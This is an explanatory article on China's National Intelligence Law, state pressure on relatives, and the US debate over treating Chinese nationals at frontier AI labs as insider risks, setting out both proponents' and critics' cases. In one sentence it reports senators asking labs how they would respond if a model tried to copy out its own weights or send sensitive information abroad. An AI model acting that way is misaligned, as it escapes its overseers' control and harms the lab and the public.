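# China's National Intelligence Law and State Leverage over Chinese Nationals Abroad

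## The law, the intelligence services and the argument about AI labs

China's National Intelligence Law sets out the powers of the country's intelligence services and everyone else's duties to them. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed it on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. No earlier public law dealt with the services' work. Most of the 32 articles concern the services themselves, including who directs them, what their officers may enter or requisition, and how the state looks after people who are harmed while helping them. Abroad, the law is best known for Article 7, which requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law".

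American officials and analysts cite that article, together with the pressure Chinese authorities put on people's relatives, to argue that Chinese nationals are a security risk at American AI companies. "Chinese nationals" here means citizens of the People's Republic of China, including those with US permanent residence. Critics reply that this reading of the law is wrong, or that an employer learns very little about a person from their nationality.

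The law came towards the end of a series of security laws. In November 2014 the Standing Committee enacted a counter-espionage law that repealed the State Security Law of 1993, according to CECC's *State Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), a page kept by the US government's commission on Chinese law and human rights. A broad National Security Law followed in July 2015. Its first article, as translated in DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015), lists among its aims the defence of "the people's democratic dictatorship" and of socialism with Chinese characteristics, so "security" covers the political system as well as the borders. The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016 and took effect four weeks before the intelligence law. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Information Technology 2026*, describe an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law,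 in force since January 2026, that added provisions on AI security.

In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, an early American commentary, Tanner (2017) called the statute a "uniquely troubling milestone" in this campaign and criticized how quickly the legislature had passed it. Tanner expected its open-ended duties to burden foreigners who do business or study in China, and especially their Chinese partners and co-workers.

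An amendment in April 2018 changed very little and left Article 7 as it was. The amended Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), differs from the original, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), in requiring two more departments, those for veterans and for medical insurance, to help resettle people who have contributed to intelligence work.

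### The services

The law assigns intelligence work to the state security organs, police intelligence units and military intelligence, and lets all of them operate in China and abroad.

The state security organs belong to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and counterintelligence service. The government created it in 1983 by merging several older bodies, some from the police ministry. Outsiders know so little about it that estimates of its staff run from 110,000 to 800,000. Its provincial and city offices do much of its foreign work. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a report for a Washington think tank on technology policy, describes how the Jiangsu provincial department targeted American aerospace technology. It also describes a hacking campaign that people working with the Hainan department ran from 2011 to 2018, using staff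 at Chinese universities to find hackers and linguists. The MSS is also a secret police force inside China, with the power to detain and question people, so it can try to recruit an engineer in California and also visit the engineer's parents in Nanjing.

The US Justice Department calls the MSS the Chinese government's "principal foreign intelligence service". In 2025 it charged two Chinese nationals with working for the ministry in the United States. One was a permanent resident living in Oregon, and the other had come to Houston on a tourist visa. Prosecutors alleged that their tasks included leaving cash at a hidden drop as payment for national security information, gathering intelligence on Navy personnel and bases, and helping to recruit others. The alleged targets were military, so the case has no direct bearing on AI labs, but it shows what American prosecutors think the MSS asks of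 people with ordinary immigration status.

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police ministry. Its work is mostly domestic, but it also pursues fugitives, corruption suspects and dissidents abroad, some of them under a campaign called Operation Fox Hunt. These pursuits are the part of its work that comes closest to transnational repression, a government's use of threats or force against people living in other countries. The ministry also collects information. MCAC, a Maryland centre for sharing threat information, passed on an announcement in which American prosecutors alleged that the MPS and the MSS both "paid handsomely" for stolen data, and that the hackers' victims included the US Treasury and US-based critics of the Chinese government.

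Military intelligence answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The law keeps it separate from the two ministries. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* describes this separation as deliberate, because an early draft implied that others might share the authority and the drafters removed that passage. The Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department runs the military's human sources, while electronic collection has moved to a newer Cyberspace Force. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* concludes from recruitment notices and procurement documents that this force has gathered older signals units into five regional bases. Older accounts, and some recent ones, still call the predecessors of these two organizations 2PLA and 3PLA. The best-known American case against military hackers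 dates from 2014, when prosecutors indicted five officers for stealing from companies such as Westinghouse and Alcoa.

### What a frontier lab has that a state might want

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. Its most concentrated asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights has the model without paying for the research or computing that produced it. The thief still needs suitable chips to run it, and the copy goes out of date as the lab trains its next model.

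The next target is the code that prepares data, runs the training across many thousands of chips and tests the result. Code is less useful alone than the weights, but it helps a rival build its own models, even after the stolen model is obsolete.

Research ideas are the hardest to guard. A researcher who knows which training method worked, and which expensive ones failed, can pass most of that on in conversation, without taking a file or leaving a record in any log. Much of this exchange is also normal, because researchers take their experience with them when they change jobs. Tromblay, who takes a severe view of Chinese espionage, grants that the movement of talent is a legitimate and even beneficial part of innovation. Lawyers argue about where experience ends and trade secrets begin even in cases that don't involve espionage.

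The Chinese state almost certainly takes an interest in frontier AI models. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, wrote about AI risks in the journal of China's internet regulator. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. His article shows that the MSS worries about frontier models, but it isn't evidence of attempted theft.

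Insider risk is the danger that someone with authorized access steals, leaks or sabotages. Tromblay divides the thieves into people who take files when they quit, people who stay in their jobs and pass material out over time, and people who give someone else access. Outsiders can also hack into a lab, or query its model many times and train a competing system on the answers, a technique called distillation. Stricter hiring would not prevent distillation, because it needs no insider. In September, Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American frontier models.

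### Who the argument is about

Public debate tends to run together several groups of people whom Chinese law and Chinese pressure reach quite differently.

Chinese nationals on US work or student visas travel on Chinese passports, which the Chinese government can decline to renew, and they depend on the US government for permission to stay. They are also the group to whom US export rules apply most directly. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), and the company may need a licence.

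Chinese nationals with US green cards are still Chinese citizens, so whatever Article 7 requires of citizens, it requires of them. But US deemed-export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Getting a green card therefore changes a researcher's status under those rules, even though their Chinese citizenship and family remain the same.

Naturalized US citizens who were born in China are generally no longer Chinese citizens. China does not recognize dual nationality, and under its nationality law a person who settles abroad and takes another citizenship automatically loses Chinese citizenship. On its face, then, Article 7's duty on "citizens" no longer covers them. But they may well have relatives still living in China, and their naturalization does not protect those relatives.

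The last group is everyone else of Chinese descent: people born in the United States, say, or in Malaysia or Singapore. Most of them have never been citizens of the People's Republic, and many have no close family there. Neither the duty nor the pressure has much to take hold of. (Taiwan is an awkward case, since Beijing counts its people as Chinese citizens without governing them.)

The law applies to people based on their citizenship, but the state's ability to pressure them depends on whether they have family in China. A naturalized American with elderly parents in Chengdu may be easier to threaten than a Chinese national whose whole family emigrated years ago. An employer who judges risk by passport will rank these two people in the wrong order.

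### The argument, link by link

Current and former US officials have warned about Chinese espionage more broadly throughout 2026. At a House hearing in June, David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, human sources, academic collaboration and investment (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). By November, US intelligence was warning that China uses private firms and ordinary citizens as well as its own agencies to steal AI and chip technology, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, has warned specifically about Chinese nationals inside the labs.

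Going from "China steals technology" to "Chinese employees are a risk" takes four claims:

1. Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services.
2. The state can punish a citizen who refuses, even one living abroad, above all through relatives in China.
3. It uses this power to obtain technology.
4. Chinese nationals at AI labs are therefore a greater insider risk than their colleagues.

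People get off at different points, and two people who reject the conclusion may agree on hardly anything else.

The broadest version of the legal duty appears in *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), a Cipher Brief opinion piece, which says Article 7 requires cooperation from "all Chinese everywhere". Official and expert warnings are often narrower. *Safeguarding Our Future*, a June 2023 bulletin from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the US office that advises companies on foreign spying, says that citizens must assist the two ministries. But the danger it identifies for American firms is that the law "may force" Chinese staff they employ in China to help. Tromblay invokes the law to explain the complicity of Chinese companies. Cory (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, also cites a "standing cooperation obligation", but in reference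 to firms and their data. An argument about a researcher in San Francisco needs something closer to the broad version, which the narrower warnings don't provide.

The argument may not need the law at all, though. Leverage is anything a state can threaten or withhold to make a person act, such as a brother's job, a mother's passport, or an exit ban that stops a visiting son from leaving China again. A government willing to use such leverage can do so with or without a statute. Someone could therefore think Article 7 is nearly irrelevant and still accept the conclusion because the state can put pressure on relatives. Someone could also think that the legal duty exists but that the state seldom enforces it on people who live overseas.

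There is plenty of evidence that people have stolen technology for Chinese buyers and agencies, but these thefts do not by themselves show that the state coerced anyone. Tromblay gives insiders' motives as "patriotism or profit", with government talent programmes offering the reward. Neither motive is coercion, and a thief who wants money could be of any nationality. An attempted intelligence operation is also not in itself evidence of stolen technology, as two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out in *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* in November 2026, after allegations that a suspected Chinese operative had targeted Nvidia's chief executive. China denies the allegations, and Nvidia's board has said that it has no reason to think any secrets got out.

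Even people who agree on everything else can disagree about the comparison with colleagues. Some think that a higher average risk justifies treating the whole group differently. Others think that the difference is too small, or that losing these researchers would do too much harm. Part of the disagreement is about whom the measures would affect. At the June hearing, John Yang, head of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Magnier reports that several witnesses and lawmakers objected to broad measures against students and researchers of Chinese descent. That group is far larger than the group of citizens Article 7 refers to, and it includes a great many Americans.

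## The case that Chinese nationals at AI labs are a security risk

The most careful proponents of this case argue that an honest researcher with parents in China may one day face a threat that no employer can do anything about, and that someone at an AI lab can do damage in one conversation. They do not accuse Chinese researchers of disloyalty. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, make the fullest version of this argument.

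### The Gladstone report

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) asks what the US government would have to do if it ever built superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a national project. The Harris brothers spent a year on the question and interviewed over 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at the leading labs. Perrigo reported in TIME, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that the brothers said an unredacted copy had circulated inside the Trump White House. Most of the report concerns data centres, supply chains and the control of AI systems. Only about three of its 62 pages deal with personnel, but later writers have relied heavily on them.

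Harris and Harris write that the MSS "targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of highest-level national policy" and gets them to collect information by pressing on their family, financial and other ties to the mainland. They know that most public accounts stress nationality rather than ethnicity. In a footnote, they explain that several former defence and intelligence officers were "very clear" that ethnicity came first, and add that some of Xi Jinping's recent statements fit this view. The news story they link to is about Xi's call for ethnic Chinese to tell Beijing's story, which is an appeal for help with propaganda and falls well short of a policy of recruiting spies by descent.

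Intelligence professionals who had worked against these operations described a "well tested escalation playbook" to Harris and Harris. It typically starts small, when a relative in China has trouble getting healthcare or loses a career opportunity. In later steps, the authorities confiscate the target's assets, imprison relatives or make them disappear, and use people already in the United States to physically intimidate the target. Harris and Harris say that US citizens of Chinese origin face this too, particularly if they have family or money in China. Even if all of this is true, the early steps would be very hard to document, because nobody can prove why a clinic turned a patient away or why a nephew missed a promotion.

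The brothers do not mention Article 7 anywhere in these pages. Their argument rests on leverage alone.

An AI researcher under this kind of pressure would have to hand over very little. Current and former lab researchers told Harris and Harris that a single algorithmic insight could sometimes let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. In the brothers' hypothetical example, a stolen insight cuts the cost of a model, including hardware, from $10 billion to $1 billion. They also point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers published three fairly simple techniques that, by the brothers' estimate, improved efficiency more than tenfold.

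DeepSeek's tenfold gain came from three techniques that Chinese researchers found and published. This supports the claim that such ideas are valuable and easy to explain, but it also suggests that China can come up with some of them unaided.

A senior researcher at a leading lab told the brothers that well over half of the lab's researchers were born abroad and that "a pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals. The brothers concede that Chinese researchers have been "invaluable" to American technology for generations. But they say all the frontier labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, and they advise the US government to assume that the Chinese government already knows every algorithmic secret the labs have.

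The evidence for this is hard to judge because the sources are anonymous. The assessment that the labs are severely penetrated came from a former defence official with counterintelligence experience. A former senior intelligence official said that unpublished Google research had reached university students in China, in cases that are not public. Intelligence officers normally speak anonymously, and the brothers may well have good reasons to believe these sources. But their more than 100 interviews covered everything in the report, including power supplies and chip packaging, and they don't say how many interviewees knew anything about pressure on Chinese researchers. A reader can't tell whether the escalation playbook comes from ten people with separate experience or from two former colleagues. The pages on personnel also don't describe any AI researcher whom China has threatened in this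 way.

The companies have said little about this risk. OpenAI told TIME that the report's claims "appear outdated", but it was responding to a former researcher's account of two technical flaws that could have exposed its weights. A year earlier, Google DeepMind responded to previous Gladstone findings by saying that it takes security seriously (The Washington Times, 2024). Neither statement addresses employees who have relatives in China.

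### The Berkeley check-ins

The brothers' most vivid evidence is a story from a former senior national security executive. A power cut in Oakland left a dormitory at the University of California, Berkeley without electricity and most of the campus without internet. The former official said the Chinese students panicked because they had to check in at set times. A student who missed a check-in might find that "maybe your mom's insulin medicine doesn't show up", or that a brother could not get permission to travel. The dormitory's resident adviser ended up talking to American counterintelligence staff.

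The brothers told the story again on Joe Rogan's podcast in April 2025. In Speak AI's machine transcript, *#2311*, one of them dates the power cut to "2019 or something" and says the students had to report everything they had seen and heard to "basically a CCP handler type thing". He also includes the family business among the things at risk. In the written version, the students only have to check in, and neither the handler nor the business appears.

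All of this comes from one unnamed person, who does not claim to have been in the building. The adviser spoke to counterintelligence staff, the official learned of it through that work, and the official told the brothers. Neither version explains how anyone found out why the students were upset. They might have been in trouble with a handler, or about to miss a reporting deadline for a government scholarship or a nightly call home.

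Much of this could be checked. The utility and the university should have records of the power cut, and the university would know who the resident adviser was. A former student willing to describe the arrangement would be good confirmation, and the messages or the app that the students used would be better. A court filing or a second official with separate knowledge would also help. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed or disputed the story.

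The hardest part to believe is that *all* the Chinese students were under this obligation. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese citizens have studied in the United States. If they had all been required to report on a schedule, there would be traces on their phones, and some of them would surely have shown these to a journalist or an immigration lawyer by now. It is much more plausible that a few students had such an arrangement.

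A similar allegation comes from Stanford, where two student journalists at the Stanford Review, Elsa Johnson and Garret Molloy, published an investigation of Chinese espionage on campus in May 2025. The podcast What the Hell Is Going On introduced them by saying that some Chinese nationals spy willingly and others are coerced into informing on friends and teachers. Their reporting makes it more believable that students in general are pressured, but it can't confirm what happened in a Berkeley dormitory.

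### From Aschenbrenner to the Senate

Harris and Harris built on an argument that had been popular in Silicon Valley for a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, wrote an internal memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that AI would soon become the world's most important military technology.

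Aschenbrenner argued that labs have to protect both their model weights and their "algorithmic secrets", and that protecting the secrets is more urgent. Stealing the weights of GPT-4, then a leading model, would not have helped China much, but the labs were already working out the methods for much stronger models. He estimated that better algorithms were making training about three times as efficient every year, so a few years of secrets could be worth as much to China as ten times the computing power, or more. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with "basically no background-checking". Anyone who knew them could be "offered $100M and recruited to a Chinese lab at any point".

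He predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but it is difficult to tell whether he was right because such leaks leave few traces.

Chinese nationality plays only a small part in Aschenbrenner's argument. He mentions the arrest of a Chinese national who took AI code from Google, and he lists threats against employees among intelligence agencies' methods, but the $100 million offer could be made to someone of any nationality. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China had fully penetrated the labs and suggested that bribing the cleaners would be enough. Harris and Harris add the risk that people with family in China could be coerced, and they cite Aschenbrenner to support their ten-minute claim.

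Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, then added the National Intelligence Law to the argument. Mahmood told the House committee on competition with China on 16 April 2026 that Article 7 requires any Chinese citizen to cooperate with intelligence work, "leaving these AI researchers little choice but to comply with Beijing's demands" (Mahmood, 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). Mahmood also argued that an AI company's secrets are only as secure as the least trustworthy researcher who knows them. This is among the most complete public statements of the argument, because it connects the legal duty, the pressure on researchers and the risk to AI labs in one paragraph.

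Mahmood also said that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American labs and research institutions took their first degree in China, and thinks that the vast majority are probably Chinese nationals. The figure comes from a 2022 survey by MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent. It covers research institutions as well as companies, and it counts people by where they studied, so it includes any who have since become American. On Rogan's podcast, one of the Harris brothers spoke of "double digit percentages" of employees at the top labs who are Chinese nationals or have ties to the mainland, which is a different group. All these figures suggest that the number is large, but none of them is a count of Chinese nationals at frontier labs, let alone of those who have access to the model weights.

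Some of Mahmood's other evidence comes from Harris and Harris, including the claim that states regularly steal model weights and a researcher's joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of it. Mahmood cites the Stanford students as evidence of pressure on researchers abroad. Mahmood also says that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones and attributes this to distillation, which has nothing to do with whom the labs employ.

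Two weeks later, on 29 April 2026, two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks, made the same argument in letters to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) contains the letters' standard text. The senators cite a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets and an "April 2025 report" whose findings, as they describe them, are those of Harris and Harris.

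The senators changed one of those findings. Harris and Harris say that China presses ethnic Chinese people abroad, and they infer that AI researchers are vulnerable. The senators wrote that the report "noted" that the CCP runs pressure campaigns against Chinese people abroad "who work on frontier AI". This presents an inference about what China could do as a finding about what it does. The senators also leave out that the sources are anonymous.

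Their questions are better than their summary. Two of the nine concern Chinese nationals directly:

- How many does the company employ, how many of them have "direct or indirect privileged access" to weights or closely related assets, and how has that number changed?
- Which roles, if any, does the company consider so sensitive that it does not let Chinese nationals hold them?

The senators also ask how many people of any nationality have such access. Together, the two answers would give the share of Chinese nationals among the people who can reach the weights, which can't be worked out from the public figures. The senators also ask how each company vets and monitors staff in privileged roles, whether it believes it can protect its weights from China, and whether it would tell the government about a theft. Finally, they ask what a company would do if one of its models tried to copy out its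 own weights or send sensitive information to China.

The senators asked for written replies by 26 May, though Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, which first reported the letters, gives the deadline as 20 May. None of the nine companies appears to have published its answers. In August, Banks wrote to the Treasury Secretary about unreleased AI models and asked how hard it would be for China to steal their weights. That letter, in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), mentions no replies to the April questions.

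### Suspecting everyone with a Chinese passport

Others who hold this view go further and treat Chinese citizenship as sufficient grounds for exclusion. On 13 January 2026, Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten other Republican senators wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department oversees the government research centres known as the national laboratories. The department had just begun the Genesis Mission, a programme to use the laboratories' data and supercomputers for AI. The senators asked for a policy "prohibiting the national laboratories from granting Chinese nationals access" to any site, information or technology, according to the extract published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026).

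The senators' main figure is 3,200, the number of Chinese nationals whom the laboratories approved for access in the 2024 fiscal year, as MeriTalk reported. It leaves out permanent residents, so they suggest there are "hundreds, perhaps thousands" more Chinese citizens. Visitors also need approval, so the figure is not a count of staff, and it doesn't show how many of these people had any contact with sensitive AI work.

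The senators make two claims about these scientists. The first is that even people with no apparent link to the Chinese government "can be compelled in one way or another" to hand over what they learn, as The Washington Times (2026) quotes the letter. The second, much stronger claim is that the laboratories are admitting Chinese nationals "who will turn everything they know over to the CCP". If the first claim is right, the laboratories have a risk to manage, and they might do it in several ways. The second would justify a complete ban much more easily, but to support it the senators would need evidence about what these scientists have actually done.

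The 2024 column in The Cipher Brief offers reasoning that might close this gap. The columnist argues that Chinese companies and citizens break the law if they refuse a request from the intelligence services, and that those who have received a request will not admit it. Foreign governments therefore can't tell who is working for Beijing, so the columnist concludes that the "only prudent response" is to treat every Chinese citizen and company as a potential intelligence collector.

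The argument is consistent and needs no evidence about any particular person. That is also its weakness, because nothing a researcher does could count in their favour. The columnist's examples are mostly companies and their products, such as Australia's exclusion of Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks and India's ban on TikTok. A government that rejects one supplier can usually buy from another, but a researcher who is excluded may lose a career and a home. The columnist also writes that law is "meaningless" as a check on power in a one-party state. If so, it is unclear why the wording of Article 7 should matter so much.

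### Exclusion, clearance or monitoring

People who agree about the danger disagree about what to do. Cotton wants to exclude Chinese nationals, at least from the national laboratories. The GATE Act would bar Chinese, Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Cuban nationals from all 17 of them (Washington Free Beacon, *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*, 2026). Democrats have blocked the Senate version in committee, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). In a follow-up letter in June, Cotton and Lee asked whether the department intends to take the milder step of moving to "reduce or cap" the number of Chinese nationals in unclassified research. The Commerce Department went further that month and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign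 nationals, including employees, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

Harris and Harris want the government to require security clearances for everyone on a national project. Vetting would look closely at where people's relatives live and where they have travelled, and monitoring would continue afterwards, including inspections of personal phones and laptops. They consider the existing Top Secret process too slow and too narrow; for instance, it does not use foreign-language sources to check an applicant's background. They propose an executive order that would let labs hire and dismiss people based on the results without facing lawsuits. But they also want to keep foreign talent, and they propose expanding a scheme that helps the national laboratories hire people from abroad. Cotton, by contrast, wants to bar Chinese nationals from those laboratories.

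Aschenbrenner would also vet people, but he would focus on those who need to know exactly how a given breakthrough works. There may be only dozens of them at a lab, and the lab could watch them closely. He points out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. For the most advanced systems, he wants security clearances, secure rooms and limits on people's freedom to leave. These measures would apply to Americans too. He accepts that they would slow research, but thinks the country should prefer somewhat slower progress to a lead that China can steal.

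David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, asks for less. His testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, said that labs should look at privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity "while protecting civil liberties and openness". It did not list nationality among these criteria. Mahmood's position is less clear. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a policy brief published on the day of the testimony, warned of a "tremendous insider threat posed by unvetted foreign nationals". But Mahmood's testimony recommends minimum security standards, protection for whistleblowers and tests of the labs' defences by the National Security Agency, and does not propose keeping anyone out.

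Much of this disagreement is about whether vetting can work. Cotton and the other January signatories think it can't, because the number of people to screen can overwhelm the Energy Department and because a background check won't reveal who belongs to the Communist Party. The coercion theory gives them a stronger reason. A background check covers only a person's past, and someone with a spotless record can still get a threatening call about their father a year later. Anyone who believes the theory should rely little on a single check at hiring, and should want either exclusion or monitoring for as long as the person has access.

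Exclusion by passport has trouble with the same theory, because it would leave in place every American citizen with family in China.

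## The case against treating nationality as the risk

Most critics of nationality rules accept that China spies on American technology companies, and several accept that some employees need close scrutiny. They disagree with Cotton and Mahmood about whether nationality is a sensible way to identify employees who will give in to pressure.

Some doubt that state pressure explains much of the theft. In *spy mania!*, published on jasmi.news, the journalist Jasmine Sun, who covered spy fears in Silicon Valley for Business Insider, describes most Chinese cases as attempts to profit from an employer's knowledge, and treats these as separate from state-sponsored infiltration. Sun also wrote in early 2025 that the Valley probably has Chinese spies, "and Russian spies, and other spies too". If Sun is right that most cases are about profit, a lab should protect itself from Chinese employees much as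 it does from anyone who might leave for a competitor.

Others take the danger more seriously but still reject nationality as the test. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 legal analysis, recommends rigorous scrutiny of the few people who could move model weights, with the outcome based on their contacts and conduct. John Yang, the civil rights advocate who spoke at the June hearing, also called the threat real in *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026) and asked for tools that fit what people do.

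Well-documented cases of Chinese officials coercing AI researchers would seriously weaken Sun's view, but they would weaken Just Security's much less because it already allows for foreign influence on employees.

### What a passport predicts

An employer can't infer from the duty in Article 7 what a person will do. Americans abroad have to file US tax returns, for example, and many don't. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, also thinks the duty is narrower than American warnings suggest. And because it applies to more than a billion people, a lab can't use it to judge which of its Chinese employees pose more risk than others.

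Proponents can answer that a person can fear a government without respecting its laws. The objection therefore weakens Mahmood's argument, which relies on Article 7, but not the Harris brothers' argument, which relies on leverage.

Critics also point out that many emigrants left to get away from the Chinese state. Asian-Americans and Pacific Islanders in National Security's *Statement on Anti-Hate and Discriminatory Practices* makes a similar point more generally, saying that immigrants and refugees who had escaped atrocities defended American freedom because they knew the alternative. Someone whose family the Chinese police have harassed is unlikely to volunteer for the MSS.

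People who hate a government can still be coerced through threats to their family, and the authorities may watch a critic's family more closely than anyone else's. Most AI researchers who emigrated probably weren't fleeing anything. A 2021 study cited in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* found that career opportunities, lifestyle, politics and personal relationships all shape where top researchers want to work. Emigrants' reasons for leaving are some evidence against willing betrayal, but little evidence of what they would do under threat.

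### Spies without Chinese passports

China has also recruited people with no Chinese nationality or ancestry. Glenn Duffie Shriver, a student from Michigan, pleaded guilty in 2010 after taking $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and applying for a job at the CIA. In 2018, a jury convicted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, of spying for China. Tromblay, who considers theft by insiders the most damaging kind, says Chinese subsidiaries and "consulting" fronts also recruit American talent.

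The best-known arrest at a frontier lab was of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. In October 2026 the authorities accused him of planting a recording device at the company's headquarters, as Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues reported in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (2026). Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. A ban on Chinese nationals would not have kept him out, and neither would the deemed-export rules, because he had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade.

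Some of the evidence for the fear doesn't concern employees. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, calls worries about Chinese nationals stealing secrets "not unfounded", but its example is a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023.

Proponents reply that they claim only that Chinese nationals are more likely to be spies or targets, not that every spy is Chinese. They can point to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, and to prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. According to Splice Today, an opinion site, the FBI called Ding's conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage. Yang cites research by Andrew Chongseh Kim in which people of Chinese descent made up 17% of those charged under the Act between 1996 and 2009 and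 52% afterwards.

Yang sees bias in the same figures. Defendants of Asian descent were twice as likely as others to be acquitted, have all charges dropped, or get probation after admitting only to false statements. Both explanations may be partly right, since Chinese agencies could recruit heavily among people of Chinese descent while American prosecutors bring weak cases against them. The figures record defendants' descent, so they don't show how many were Chinese nationals.

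### What exclusion would cost

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that excluding researchers from China would cause a far larger loss than any it prevented. He told Nikkei Asia, in *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, that nobody can know how many people are spying. But he estimates that researchers from China do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and he finds it hard to imagine theft on that scale. Sun adds that some teams at AI labs have no one with a US passport.

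Critics also fear that excluded researchers would go to work for China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and who, in 2019, worked at US institutions and had papers at a leading AI conference. By 2025, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities and three for other countries. The ten included Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and later founded Moonshot AI, the company that makes the Kimi models. Two others of the ten took leading roles at large Chinese technology companies.

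The other 87 were still in the United States. Despite visa delays, pandemic travel bans and several years of public suspicion, they had stayed at close to the usual rate for Chinese researchers with American doctorates. This is evidence against the claim that suspicion alone drives established researchers out. Suspicion may still put off newcomers, since Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of the best researchers now stay in China from the start.

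Someone banned from doing frontier research in California could still do it in Beijing. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, made the same point to Nikkei Asia. China has created a visa for scientists and offers large grants to recruit them, but it attracts few foreigners. In 2025 there were about 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for each researcher who had moved in the other direction, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less interventionist foreign policy, calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm", though it wants tighter controls in sensitive fields.

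Proponents of a ban reply, first, that it can have exceptions. Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary for science at the Energy Department, recommended to a Senate committee that the national laboratories exclude Chinese nationals by default and let the department make exceptions, as Han reported in the South China Morning Post. Their second reply is that Sheehan's comparison is too broad, because it weighs everything Chinese researchers contribute against everything anyone might steal. It is a strong argument against removing these researchers from American AI, but a much weaker one against keeping a few of them away from model weights.

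The second reply is that researchers who go home take their experience with them even if they never steal anything. The Australian article suggests that employers should treat "flight risk" as real when hiring and training. MeriTalk's report on Cotton's January letter mentions a private intelligence report that counted 162 Chinese nationals who had returned to Chinese universities and research. A hawk would say America should have been slower to train Yang Zhilin, while Sheehan would say it failed to keep him. Which of them is right depends on how many researchers would leave anyway, and in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample most did not leave.

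### Who would report an approach

When a Chinese official threatens a researcher's family, the researcher may be the only person in the United States who knows, so the lab needs them to report the threat. But they have good reason to keep quiet if reporting it could mean losing their access, their job and, if they are on a work visa, their right to stay in the country.

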